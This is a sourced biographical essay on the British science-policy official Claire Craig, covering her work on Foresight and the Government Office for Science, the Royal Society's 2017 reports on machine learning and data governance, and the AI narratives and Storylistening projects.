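# Claire Craig's career in science advice, from the UK Government Office for Science to The Queen's College, Oxford

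## From geophysics to Foresight and the Government Office for Science, to 2016

Claire Craig is a British geophysicist and former civil servant who has spent most of her career working on how governments obtain and use research. She ran Foresight, a UK government programme of science-based studies of long-term issues, and later led the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. In 2016 she moved to the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, to lead its policy work, and from 2019 to 2025 she was Provost (head) of The Queen's College, Oxford. She appears as Claire Diacopoulos Craig on some recent pages.

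### Science advice in the UK government

Science advice means giving research evidence and expert judgement to people who make public decisions. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser is at the centre of the UK's system and advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on science and engineering. Harold Wilson created the post in 1964. In *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Whitehall*, Doubleday and Wilsdon (2013) list eleven holders up to 2013, all men, and trace much of the present system to lessons from the BSE ("mad cow") crisis of the mid-1990s. Three of them matter for Craig's career: David King (2000 to 2008), John Beddington (2008 to 2013) and Mark Walport (from April 2013).

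Beddington described the adviser's job, in the same collection, as "a conduit of advice rather than a single expert opinion". Another contributor, Geoff Mulgan, argued that an eminent scientist who joins a department without a broker's skills may change very little. A House of Lords committee had instead put standing in the scientific community first. Much of the brokering falls to the officials who support the adviser, and Craig worked as one of them.

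Those officials work in the Government Office for Science. It was called the Office of Science and Technology until April 2006, when it became the Office of Science and Innovation, with King at its head (*OST renamed in rejig*, Times Higher Education, 2006). It took its present name later. In his slides *Horizon Scanning Through Science*, King (2003) divided the office's work into reactive and proactive. His example of reactive work was the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, when government needed scientists at once. Foresight was one of his examples of proactive work.

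### Education and early posts

Craig read natural sciences at Newnham College, Cambridge, specialised in physics and took a first, then did a doctorate in geophysics at St John's College. In Newnham Associates' *Claire Craig*, a short profile in her own words, she says her doctorate was on numerical modelling of the Earth's mantle, the thick layer of hot rock between the crust and the core. The rock is solid, but over millions of years heat makes it circulate. Geophysicists can't watch this happen, so they calculate the flow on a computer and check the results against things they can measure, such as the geoid, the surface that the sea would take up under gravity alone. Bumps in the geoid reflect the distribution of mass below. Craig's thesis, *Numerical modelling of mantle convection and the geoid*, dates from 1985, but an older version of Wikipedia's *Claire Craig* puts the doctorate in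 1986. Cambridge may have conferred the degree some months after she finished the thesis, but 1985 is the safer year.

She did postdoctoral research at the University of Texas at Austin in 1986 and 1987. According to the University of Bath's oration for her honorary degree, she then worked at the Home Office, the consultancy McKinsey & Company (1997 to 1999) and At-Bristol, a hands-on science centre where she was commercial and marketing director. The Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment says she also ran the Environment Group at the Confederation of British Industry, the employers' organisation. The Forum says she "originally" joined the civil service to run Foresight, which omits her time at the Home Office. Durham University, in *Dr Claire Craig, CBE*, says she moved to the Royal Society when she left the civil service for the second time, which would fit an early spell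 at the Home Office and a later return for Foresight.

Craig's starting date at Foresight is uncertain. She says she was a senior civil servant for 15 years, which would mean she became one in about 2001 if those years ran to 2016 without a long break.

### Foresight after 2002

Foresight existed before Craig ran it. Between 1999 and 2002 it worked through 13 panels. Patricia Hewitt, the trade and industry secretary, told the UK Parliament in June 2002 that industrialists chaired eight of them and that business supplied about half of the members. *From flood science to flood policy* (Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues, 2013) quotes with approval the science-policy scholar Ben Martin's remark that this version "rather ran into the sands in 2000". King replaced the panels with a rolling series of projects, each an in-depth study of one subject.

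Craig ran the new version of Foresight and turned it into a working programme, but she did not found Foresight, and King made the decision to recast it. The University of Bath credits her with its "leadership". Craig, in her entry in The Queen's College, Oxford's *Viewing archives for Honorary Fellows*, writes more carefully of "my part in developing" it. She became a CBE (Commander of the Order of the British Empire) for this work in 2006.

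The first step in a project was to choose the subject. Hewitt said King would host a meeting of leading innovators from industry and academia in July 2002 to produce about a dozen ideas. Consultation with business, academics and departments would follow before the programme was settled. Without waiting for this process, King picked the subjects of two pilots himself, one on flood and coastal defence and one on cognitive systems. He first consulted the old panels, the steering group and departments, and ministers endorsed the choice.

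*The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) describes how the projects ran at the time. A small core team of researchers led each project, and senior civil servants oversaw it. The team held workshops across disciplines and commissioned science reviews, in which academics summarised the state of their field. It used scenarios (contrasting accounts of how society might develop) to think about what the science could mean decades ahead. Foresight aimed to hand the results to a department that would act on them, and checked after a year what had happened. Because the findings did not bind the government, experts could be blunt, but a department with other priorities could ignore the report.

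### Future Flooding

The flood project, which ran from 2002 to 2004, went further than an expert review because it included new modelling. King asked how the risks of flooding and coastal erosion in the UK might change over the next 100 years, and what government and the private sector should do about them. The project looked 30 to 100 years ahead, which is the scale on which flood defence works. *Future Flooding*, the Office of Science and Technology's summary of April 2004, noted that engineers were already studying how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier around 2030, and that some of the Victorian sewers would be 250 years old by the end of the century.

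The team built four scenarios for British society in the 2080s instead of trying to forecast it. The scenarios combined two uncertainties: whether power would move up to international institutions or stay at national and local level, and whether people would put consumption or community first. The team paired World Markets (international and consumerist) with high greenhouse gas emissions, National Enterprise (national and consumerist) with medium-high, Local Stewardship (local and community-minded) with medium-low, and Global Sustainability (international and community-minded) with low.

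In this analysis, risk meant probability multiplied by consequences. A flood that would do £500 million of damage and had a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year counted as a risk of £5 million a year. Panels of scientists first judged how strongly each driver would affect flood risk under each scenario. Their estimates went into a national computer model, which combined the Environment Agency's risk assessment software with very large geographical databases. The model traced water from a source, such as a storm surge, along a pathway, such as a river channel or a street, to the people, buildings and habitats it could harm. The baseline runs assumed that spending and methods would stay the same, to show policymakers the risk of continuing unchanged.

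Flood damage at the time averaged about £1.4 billion a year. In every scenario, annual losses were higher by the 2080s, with the increase ranging from less than £1 billion under Local Stewardship to around £27 billion under World Markets. Much of that difference comes from wealth, since a richer country that builds on its flood plains has more to lose. As a share of national income, losses differed much less between scenarios and were highest under National Enterprise, which combined quite severe climate change with poor growth.

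The team also modelled the effects of better management. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011), a combination of engineering and other measures could cut river and coastal damage in the worst case from about £20 billion a year to about £2 billion. Keeping river and coastal risk near its existing level would cost an average of £1 billion to £2 billion a year over 50 years, compared with the £464 million or so that the UK spent on managing it in 2003–04.

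In 2007 the Treasury announced that government expenditure on flood and coastal erosion risk would rise from £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11, and it cited the Foresight report in explaining the increase. (Dunleavy and colleagues give the starting figure as £500 million, but the Treasury text quoted by the Government Office for Science gives £600 million.) It is less clear how much of the rise was due to Foresight. Dunleavy and colleagues write both that the project "partially influenced" the decision and that it "led to" the increase. Severe floods in England that summer had also given ministers a more immediate reason to spend.

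The 2011 review credits the project with a clear effect on policy, but it too has a weakness, because two of its four authors, Edward Evans and Edmund Penning-Rowsell, had belonged to the project's lead expert group. Writing with colleagues in 2013, the same two men still called the project's influence profound but were more cautious about cause and effect. They concluded that the project had added impetus to a policy change already under way and made it easier to justify, but had not created it. Since both men had good reason to claim more, this is probably the best estimate there is.

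### Cognitive Systems

The other pilot, Cognitive Systems, had no department waiting for it. It brought together neuroscience, which studies how brains perceive, learn and decide, and computer science, where researchers were trying to build machines that could do some of the same things.

Dunleavy and colleagues list the project under April 2002, in a list where the other dates are those of published reports. But Hewitt told Parliament on 10 June 2002 that the two pilots had "just been announced", so the project cannot have finished by April. That date is either roughly when work began or a mistake. The review contains at least one other mistake of this kind, since its opening note gives July 2002 as the date of the public version of a report delivered in May 2008.

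The researchers did not expect government to pay much attention to their work. "The corridors of power are far away", one of them told the reviewers, and another thought that the work would not have been close to policy even if the subject had been mature. Dunleavy and colleagues struggled to find any specific, major effect on government, though they found references to the project across an unusually wide range of departments, with few in any one of them. Its effect on research was clearer, because it helped to shape later programmes at the research councils, which distribute public money for science. That may be the fairer test for a project of this type, although it was the flood project that showed ministers what Foresight could do for them.

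### The 2008 review of eight projects

Foresight commissioned the review from the Public Policy Group at the London School of Economics (LSE) in early 2008. The reviewers carried out 50 interviews with researchers, officials and other users. They also surveyed professionals online, searched the press and counted web references to each report, with separate searches of government and university sites. They ranked the projects in four bands.

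| Overall impact | Projects, with the dates in the review |
|---|---|
| Consistent and major in most sectors | Tackling Obesities (October 2007); Future Flooding (April 2004) |
| Major, but inconsistent across sectors | Infectious Diseases (April 2006); Brain Science, Addiction and Drugs (July 2005) |
| Moderate in some sectors | Cognitive Systems (April 2002, but see above); Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention (June 2004); Intelligent Infrastructure Systems (January 2006) |
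| Low or uncertain | Exploiting the Electromagnetic Spectrum (April 2004) |

Craig did not head Foresight for all of these projects. Her successor, Sandy Thomas, directed the Nuffield Council on Bioethics until 2006, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sandy Thomas*, which suggests that Craig left Foresight around that year. Tackling Obesities, one of the two most successful projects, came out in October 2007, after her time as head. Future Flooding and the brain science study date from her time there, and her biographies regularly mention both subjects.

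The client paid for the review, which invites suspicion, and many of the interviewees had worked on the projects they were judging. Most of the survey respondents were academics in science and engineering, who could say little about effects elsewhere. Web references measure how visible a report is, and a department can post a document without reading it. Still, the review by Dunleavy and colleagues was not flattering. When a researcher told them that the Department for Transport had used the Intelligent Infrastructure scenarios in its planning, they looked for someone at the department to confirm it and found nobody.

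Their main complaint was about research questions. Teams sometimes commissioned a range of science reviews, in some cases fifteen or more, before deciding what they wanted to know, and then could not pull the results together. Many people remarked on Foresight's "elite feel", though the researchers on the whole enjoyed it, and it gave some of them access to government. Interviewees also complained of a bias towards the natural sciences and a website on which the main report was hard to find. One interviewee recalled of Brain Science that "there was a fanfare and then it went flat", and the reviewers thought this could apply to many of the other projects. The two leading projects had both appeared shortly before a major government strategy on the same subject, and a department had taken on each of them. Timing and a willing department seem to have mattered at least as much as the quality of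 the science.

### The Delivery Unit and the Office for Science

Craig went from Foresight to the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, a central government team that pressed departments to achieve results. There she worked on the Capability Reviews of the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office, which assessed how well equipped they were to do their jobs. She was also director of strategy at the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition and consumer regulator, and at the Department of Trade and Industry. The University of Bath places the Delivery Unit after her appointment at the Government Office for Science. The Cambridge Forum and the Centre for Science and Policy, in *Dr Claire Craig*, place it after Foresight, which is more likely because the Department of Trade and Industry ceased to exist under that name in 2007.

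She was at the Office for Science by July 2012, and the Cambridge Forum's profile, which dates from Beddington's time as adviser, describes her as leading it. She stayed on under Walport. Durham University says she worked for three chief scientific advisers. Judging by the dates, these were probably King, Beddington and Walport.

Sources disagree about her title. Durham, Bath and Craig's own account at Queen's give it as "Director". The Royal Society lists her as "Former Deputy Head", and the Cambridge Forum gives her title as "Deputy Head" but describes her in its first sentence as leading the Office. Most likely, they all mean the same job. The chief scientific adviser is formally the head, as King was in 2006, and a senior official runs the organisation underneath. The Government Office for Science's *GO Science organisation chart 2024* shows that official directly below the adviser, with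 the title of Director.

Her own share of the Office's work is hard to isolate because most of it was issued in the adviser's name. Some of it concerned emergencies or preparation for them. In the summer of 2012, Beddington worked with scientists and engineers on contingency planning for the London Olympics, according to the Government Office for Science's *Annual review 2012 2013*. The Office's other task was to get departments to use evidence better, and in the same months it published reviews of science and engineering at the Foreign Office and the energy department.

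Craig's role is clearer in a debate about science advice itself. In July 2012 she met Robert Doubleday, James Wilsdon and others to plan the seminars that led to their 2013 collection, in which they thank her for advice and guidance. Several of the essays criticised the system she was helping to run. Beddington, as he left office, regretted the lack of a senior voice for social research, and Wilsdon and the historian Rebekah Higgitt suggested that Foresight try a "hindsight project" using historians. Craig was moving in a similar direction. She had modelled the mantle, and her Cambridge Forum profile lists the limits of modelling in decision-making among her interests. It also lists the use of fiction and non-fiction narrative in science and policy, which she later developed with the literary scholar Sarah Dillon as "storylistening".

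In 2014, under Walport, the Office published *Innovation: managing risk, not avoiding it*. The title gives the position: governments should handle the risks of new technology instead of trying to escape them. It was the chief scientific adviser's report and not Craig's, though Durham University names risk among the subjects she covered as Director. She left for the Royal Society in 2016, and two years later published a short book drawing on her time in government, *How Does Government Listen to Scientists?*

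## The Royal Society's work on machine learning and data, 2016 to 2019

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is a self-governing fellowship of scientists, engineers and medical researchers. It is independent of government, so Craig was now advising ministers from outside. According to the Society's profile of her, its Science Policy Centre dealt with policy for science (such as how the country funds and organises research), wider science policy, and education.

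The sources give two titles for her post. The profile calls her "Director of Science Policy" and still names Walport as the government's chief scientific adviser, so it must date from before he left that job in 2017. In 2018 her publisher and the University of Oxford's *The Queen's College pre-elects first female Provost* both called her Chief Science Policy Officer. The University of Bath uses the later title for the whole period from 2016. This was most likely one job whose title the Society changed.

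The Society produced two large reports on AI and data in 2017. Craig led the policy staff, but other people chaired both working groups, and the conclusions belong to those groups.

### The machine learning report

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a computer system learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The Society began its machine learning project in November 2015, before Craig arrived, and published the report on 25 April 2017. Peter Donnelly, a professor of statistical science at Oxford, chaired the working group, according to the press release reprinted in Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017).

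The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) called for action on data, skills, business, society and research. The group wanted government to release more public data in machine-readable form. Where data were too sensitive to publish, it suggested giving particular users access under binding legal limits, as UK Biobank does with its volunteers' health records. It wanted schools to teach the basic ideas of machine learning within five years. It asked government to consider paying for new master's courses and to give machine learning a share of the 1,000 extra PhD places just announced. It also said that small firms needed advice on using the technology and that postgraduates in the field needed training in ethics. The group asked research funders to support research that could affect public trust, such as work on making a system's decisions interpretable or protecting privacy.

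Its most consequential advice was against creating governance structures "for machine learning per se". The group thought each sector should handle questions about its own uses, because a system that recommends films and one that reads cancer scans can share a method but pose very different risks. The World Economic Forum (2017) slightly overstated this advice by reporting it as a veto on regulation specific to machine learning and a preference for each industry's existing rules. The group accepted that some sectors might have no suitable regulator, and it wanted a new framework for data, which it left to a second study.

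### The public dialogue

The Society hired the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out what the public thought. Its *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) describes three exercises. In January and February 2016, interviewers questioned 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes across Great Britain. In March, 28 people in London and 27 in Birmingham spent a Friday evening and a Saturday discussing the subject. Two smaller groups met for shorter evening sessions, one in Oxford with ten people who were comfortable with technology and one in Huddersfield with eight who tended to rely heavily on services such as health care and employment support. Later, 244 people signed up to an online community with five weeks of activities.

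The workshops were a public dialogue, a structured discussion in which members of the public learn about a technology and consider its uses, risks and benefits. The survey recorded first reactions. Only 9% of respondents had heard the term "machine learning", though 89% knew of at least one of the eight uses the interviewers listed. On the technology as a whole, 29% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, 29% thought the reverse and 36% rated them equal, but opinions of particular uses varied far more.

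| Use of machine learning | Benefits greater (%) | Equal (%) | Risks greater (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition to catch criminals | 61 | 18 | 15 |
| Recognising speech and answering questions | 54 | 27 | 13 |
| Helping to diagnose patients from records | 40 | 23 | 30 |
| Robots that help at home, for example with older people | 38 | 28 | 28 |
| Driverless vehicles | 27 | 22 | 45 |
| Advertising based on browsing habits | 24 | 40 | 28 |
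| Military robots that make their own decisions | 22 | 23 | 48 |
| Stock market investment | 18 | 31 | 41 |

Some of this comes from the wording. The facial recognition question mentioned catching criminals but not mistaken matches, so the 61% is weak evidence of support for the technology in general.

The survey included a small experiment. Interviewers asked half of the sample to imagine that a computer invested their retirement savings without anyone's approval, and 24% said they would be comfortable with this. The other half were told that a human adviser would approve or reject each investment, and 34% said they would be comfortable. The share who were "not at all comfortable" was 44% in the first group and 25% in the second.

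People in the workshops cared less about how the algorithms worked than about who was using them and why. "I don't know how to fly an aeroplane, but I trust the pilot," said one participant in Birmingham. They asked who would benefit, whether the task needed a machine at all, and how serious a wrong decision would be. They feared physical harm and the loss of jobs, choices and human contact. They also wanted reasons for decisions. The Oxford group accepted that an algorithm might decide on a mortgage, but expected it to tell rejected applicants which test they had failed.

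Workshop participants' views on regulation were close to the report's position. They mostly wanted one or more independent regulators, funded by government but separate from it, and seemed to assume that different uses would need different rules. But Ipsos MORI had built the workshops around case studies from eight fields, and it acknowledged that this made a general view harder to reach. Discussing one field at a time also tends to produce separate answers for each. The survey is better evidence that context matters, because its respondents had not been through the workshops and still judged different uses very differently.

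Craig presented the project to the Foundation for Science and Technology, a London discussion forum, on 14 November 2017. Her slides for the talk, *Machine learning* (Craig, 2017), list 60,000 digital interactions, 15,000 face-to-face encounters, 1,500 "wider contributions" and 500 participating practitioners. The two largest figures measure the project's reach, and its evidence about opinion came from roughly 1,300 people.

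She also listed the questions people ask about a new technology, and set them beside the 2014 government report on innovation and risk. People want to know who benefits and who carries the risks, who pays and whether that is fair, and what the alternatives are. They also ask what values are at stake, who is in control, what the unexpected consequences might be, and whom or what they can trust. She noted that the answers depend on the context. None of these questions is about how the technology works, which fits what Ipsos MORI heard in the workshops.

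### Data governance and human flourishing

The second study appeared on 29 June 2017. The Society wrote it with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. The plant biologist Ottoline Leyser and the legal scholar Genevra Richardson co-chaired it. *Data management and use* (Leyser and Richardson, 2017) argued that societies had to decide who gains most from the use of data and who bears most of the risk.

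Older rules depended on knowing which data were sensitive, and new methods of analysis had made that hard to tell. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use* reports an example from a seminar the academies held that October. A company can promise never to share a customer's personal data, then infer the customer's preferences from those data and sell the inferences. The company has kept its promise, but the buyer still learns a good deal about the customer.

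The working group's answer was a single guiding principle, that systems for governing data should promote human flourishing. Under it came four others, set out in the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017):

- protect individual and collective rights and interests;
- make trade-offs openly, accountably and inclusively;
- look for good practice, and learn from failure as well as success;
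- strengthen existing democratic governance.

Davis (2018), writing as the British Academy's head of policy in *The importance of governance in today's data driven world*, said the group had kept "flourishing" broad as a reminder that data should serve people. Hospital patients may flourish because researchers can use their records or because the records stay private, and the principle is too broad to settle which matters more. In practice, people would have to rely mostly on the four lower principles, which mainly concern how to reach a decision.

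The group therefore wanted a new body to look after the whole system. It would watch for problems, help to set standards and point out gaps, while existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, continued their own work. The Society took up the idea of flourishing again in 2019, when it published a discussion paper on the subject with ALLEA, the federation of European academies. The Royal Society's *Academies call for a sustainable European data governance approach* (2019) introduced the paper.

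### Influence on two new institutions

The University of Bath says that the reports Craig worked on informed the creation of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute. There is good but limited evidence for this in the Centre's case. According to Research Professional News, Matt Hancock, then the digital minister, backed the idea of an advisory body on the radio on the day the joint report appeared. The government announced the Centre in the Budget that November. Davis, who worked for one of the academies, called the Centre "in part a direct response" to their recommendation. Taylor (2020), who chaired the Centre and had less reason to favour the academies, wrote in *Using data for the public good* that the joint report "helped set the wheels in motion".

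But the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) traced the Centre to a commitment in the Conservative manifesto, which came out before the June 2017 election and so before the academies' joint report. The consultation also credited earlier calls from a House of Commons committee and the Royal Statistical Society. Its list of 14 publications and initiatives that shaped the plan includes both of the Royal Society's 2017 reports and one on AI from Craig's old office.

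The academies' contribution is easier to see in the Centre's design. To support the case for a new body, the consultation cites 24 pages of the joint report and one page from each of the other two. The government proposed that the Centre should analyse and anticipate, agree and articulate best practice, and advise on action. In their reply, the British Academy and Royal Society said this mirrored their own list of functions. Their list had also included enforcement and remedies for harm, but they agreed that the Centre itself should have no regulatory powers. The consultation also repeated the machine learning report's central point that governance is often needed for the applications rather than the technology itself. It is fair to say that the academies' work informed the proposal, but nothing in the record distinguishes Craig's part from that of the working groups.

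The link to the Ada Lovelace Institute is more direct, because the Society helped to set it up. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, founded the institute in 2018 on its own initiative and with its own money, and named the Society among eight contributing partners.

The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) confirmed that the Centre would start on an interim basis and be given a statutory footing later. It still had none in February 2024, when the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. By then it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had lost its advisory board. It had none of the durability, visibility or independence from government that the academies had asked for. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, kept its name and its independence, and its *Our funders* page names the Nuffield Foundation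 as its funder.

Government policy stayed close to the sector-by-sector approach for some years. In a white paper of March 2023, the government proposed no general AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles in their own fields. This approach has since become harder to apply. The Society's report described systems that did well at specific tasks, but one general-purpose model can now draft a contract, discuss a patient's symptoms and write software, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for it. Later in 2023 the government created what is now the AI Security Institute to test the most advanced models, whatever their use. The Labour government elected in 2024 said it intended to place legal requirements on the developers of those models. The 2017 group had aimed to look only five to ten years ahead, and its advice remained sound for most of that time.

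### *How Does Government Listen to Scientists?*

Craig set out her own views in a 70-page book that Palgrave Macmillan published in the summer of 2018, with a 2019 copyright date. She dedicated it to "Dave, John and Mark", evidently the three advisers she had served, and to the women who would soon hold the post. Angela McLean became the first woman to hold it in 2023.

In the preface to *How Does Government Listen to Scientists?*, Craig (2019) organises a very wide subject around the fact that in the end "a human being has to make a decision". That person, usually a minister or a mayor, has to decide about the future using observations from the past, and then defend the choice in public. Science can narrow the uncertainty, but it can't settle a policy question alone, because values and competing interests are also involved. Craig warns that a dispute over a narrow scientific point can draw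 attention away from a harder argument that nobody wants to have. Advisers must also accept being wrong in small ways, starting with the accuracy they lose when they explain a specialist idea simply.

This focus on one decision-maker is useful to a scientist about to brief a minister, but it describes some decisions better than others. The Future Flooding project gave impetus to a policy change that was already under way and that no single meeting decided. Craig allows for this in her article about the book for its publisher, where she says only that government "sometimes" comes down to such moments. She is also generous to politicians, writing that scientists who meet a minister generally find someone "well-intentioned, smart and interested". The obstacles she discusses most are ignorance and false expectations on both sides, and a reader who thinks that ministers often ignore evidence for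 political reasons may find this too kind. Published criticism of the book is scarce. The Hikama Editorial Board (2021) featured it in a public policy journal, but printed only an abstract, with no assessment.

Craig co-wrote two practical papers in 2018. The first, a comment in *Nature* led by the epidemiologist Christl Donnelly, argued that evidence synthesis, which means gathering and weighing all the research on a question, is most useful to policymakers when it is inclusive, rigorous, transparent and accessible. The second, led by the computer scientist Muffy Calder in *Royal Society Open Science*, was a guide to computational modelling for decisions. It mainly argued that data and technical skill are not enough, and that the people who commission and use a model must work closely with its builders and understand what it is for.

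Craig writes in the book that models and stories can both be "seductive", models because they can look more certain than they are and stories because they can make one future seem inevitable. She argues that a society needs to notice how it is using them when it debates what to do. Her example of the danger of stories is the press coverage of the machine learning report, which she considered sober and authoritative. A broadsheet newspaper ran its article beside a photograph of the Terminator, the killer robot of the films. After decades in government, she found this extremely frustrating, but it also made her curious, and she says both feelings drove the book. She thought the picture might just catch the reader's eye, or it might add a little fear that would affect public opinion and then policy. It could also stand for global forces that people feel they cannot stop. She argues that an adviser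 has to know which of these is happening. By the time the book came out, she was involved in a study of such stories.

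## Stories about AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from 2017

The study was the AI narratives project, which the Royal Society ran jointly with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies AI and its effects on society. Craig worked on it for the Society. The Centre has a page about her among its people, but the page describes her as the Society's Director of Science Policy and mentions no post at the Centre. The Centre's page about the project lists her first among the final report's seven authors and appears to name her as a project leader. A grant to the Centre paid for three of the others, Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, but the report's funding note does not list Craig with them. She was a collaborator, and there is no evidence that the Centre employed her.

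### The AI narratives project

The project grew out of questions raised by the Society's public dialogue on machine learning. It included four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, with more than 150 experts from universities, the media, business and government. The first covered which stories about intelligent machines were most common and where they came from, and the second covered how people had talked about earlier technologies. The third, held during the Centre's annual conference, was about the effect of stories on AI research. At the fourth, journalists, artists and science communicators discussed what they could do differently. Craig spoke at the first and third. In June 2018 she also joined a panel, "Stop the Terminator Chat", that Dillon hosted at the CogX technology festival.

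The Royal Society's report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* is dated November 2018 but came out on 11 December. It covers stories told in the English-speaking West, both fiction and non-fiction such as news coverage and advertising.

The team found that these stories usually give intelligent machines human bodies. People who think of humans as the cleverest animals tend to picture other intelligent beings in human form. Fictional machines also do human jobs, as when C-3PO works as a translator and diplomat in *Star Wars*, and films need actors. The bodies are often exaggerated. The Terminator is hugely muscular, and in *Ex Machina* the man who must judge whether a female robot has human-like intelligence gets the task because he will find her attractive.

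The stories also run to extremes. One analysis presented at the workshops paired each great hope for AI with a fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | People lose their humanity |
| Freedom from work | People become obsolete |
| Entertainment and companionship on demand | People become alienated from each other |
| New means of defence and security | Machines enslave or destroy people |

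Finally, a narrow range of people writes the best-known stories. The team attributed this partly to prejudice and unequal access to money and training, and partly to the film business, which prefers to finance what has already sold. Plots need conflict, so a disaster is also easier to write than a contented society. Other stories depict AI differently. In Japan the most familiar intelligent machine is Doraemon, a podgy and friendly robot cat. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* features a vast system, rather than a robot, on which everyone depends until it fails.

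The team thought this mattered because stories could lead to bad decisions. False hopes could inflate a bubble, draw research money away from other fields and persuade governments not to regulate an industry that needed rules. When the bubble burst, the public might stop trusting the technology and its advocates. False fears could lead to rules that stifled useful work, waste time on regulating something that would never need it, or put people off technology that would have helped them.

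Its examples came from the second workshop, where scientists and others who had been close to earlier arguments described how they had gone. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised nuclear power "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting him decades later. Genetically modified crops attracted anger about multinational companies and the legacy of colonialism, so arguments about the crops were often really about who would control them and who would profit. Climate scientists found that words such as "uncertainty" and "low confidence" meant different things to the public than to them. For AI, the team advised being open about uncertainty, bringing in a wider range of storytellers and holding more public dialogues. It ruled out trying to control what stories people told because it considered this neither possible nor desirable.

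These conclusions came from discussions, and the team did not measure how stories affect public opinion or policy. The cases rely especially on the recollections of people who had been involved, and the team did not compare them with technologies that spread without much argument. Some measurements came from elsewhere. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first workshop, found that films about AI often dealt with control or its loss. *Scary Robots*, by Cave and Coughlan, reported a national survey in which 42% of people in the UK could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. The survey result fits the finding about bodies, but it can't show that films led people to associate AI with robots.

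For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars, who all thought the polarised way people talk about AI was unhelpful. The scholars wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as health care and housework. But the researchers noted that they had studied experts' beliefs about the stories, not the stories themselves.

### Human-like AI, "decades or centuries" away

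The team's argument about false fears depended on its forecast that human-like AI "may take decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all". The team warned that too much attention to implausible AI and humanoid robots could overshadow existing problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure.

Eight years later, the forecast of "centuries" looks much too cautious, even if the meaning of "human-like" is debatable. General-purpose AI models still make mistakes on some things that people find easy, but they now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

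Fear of losing control of AI has also become a mainstream concern among specialists. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. As of late 2026, some leading researchers think humans could lose control within a few years, while others expect much slower change. Because experts themselves now disagree, the fear can't be dismissed as something the public picked up from films.

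The concern also predated 2018. As an example of extravagant hope, the report quotes a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists, who wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history. The quotation omits their next sentence, in which they warned that it might also be the last.

The team was right that stories about AI focus too much on robot bodies. The systems that worry researchers today are programs running in data centres, and a picture of a metal skeleton doesn't help people understand them. Bias and privacy also remain problems. It is harder to judge whether fear of the future draws attention away from them, because the team offered no evidence that it does, and a government can work on both.

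Some people at the workshop said that fear had helped make safety part of the culture of nuclear research. The team drew the lesson that extreme fear can get safety considered early, but did not reconcile this with its warning about false fears. The nuclear lesson has turned out to be the more useful of the two, since nobody could be sure in 2018 which fears were false. The Royal Society has archived the project's page, *AI narratives*, with a notice that the content may not represent the Society's current position.

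### *Storylistening*

The second workshop also led to a book by Craig and Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge. The 2018 report announced it as *Listen: Taking Stories Seriously*, but Routledge published it in November 2021 as *Storylistening: Narrative Evidence and Public Reasoning*. Public reasoning is their term for how governments, experts and the public debate and make collective decisions. Storylistening means analysing stories to obtain evidence for those decisions. They call this narrative evidence and intend it to be used alongside science.

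Craig and Dillon (2022) define stories broadly. In a talk at the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, they described a story as an internally consistent account of causes in a system with agents in it. This definition includes novels, company publicity and rumours on social media. They are much more interested in what a group can learn from stories than in how a story makes one reader feel. Dillon said she had begun with a polemic against the idea that fiction makes people kinder by making them empathise. She could find no good evidence for it, so she wanted a better reason to take stories seriously.

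The book describes four functions of stories: they offer points of view, help to form collective identities, serve as models and help people to anticipate the future. When the chair of the Oxford talk asked for a worked example, Craig chose AI and employment, where a government might want to know how to regulate automated systems that make decisions about work across many companies at once.

Officials first have to decide what the problem is, and stories can help through their "points of view" function. Officials who start from the familiar robot that takes someone's job will count jobs. Craig and Dillon (2021), in a blog post also called *Storylistening*, suggest looking at stories about alien intelligences, because some of these explore how a society lives with a mind that is spread out and has no human form. An official who started there might ask who is responsible when several firms'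 software reaches a decision together.

Collective identities concern who shares which stories. Entrepreneurs have told theirs very successfully, so Craig would also gather the stories of people whose jobs were under threat. Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard studied what AI researchers read and found that fiction plays a part in their choice of career and research.

The book's account of modelling is more technical. James Eric Siburt, reviewing it for the British Society for Literature and Science, explains that it borrows a theory of scientific models known as DEKI, for denote, exemplify, key and impute. A model denotes a target, as a map stands for a city. It exemplifies some features and leaves out others. A key, like the map's scale, converts the exemplified features into claims, which the user then imputes to the real city. Forster's machine could serve as a model of a society that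 relies on one automated system. The story exemplifies the loss of skills that people no longer need, and the key would have to turn this into a claim about, say, a welfare office whose staff have stopped making decisions themselves. Officials could then check whether the claim was true.

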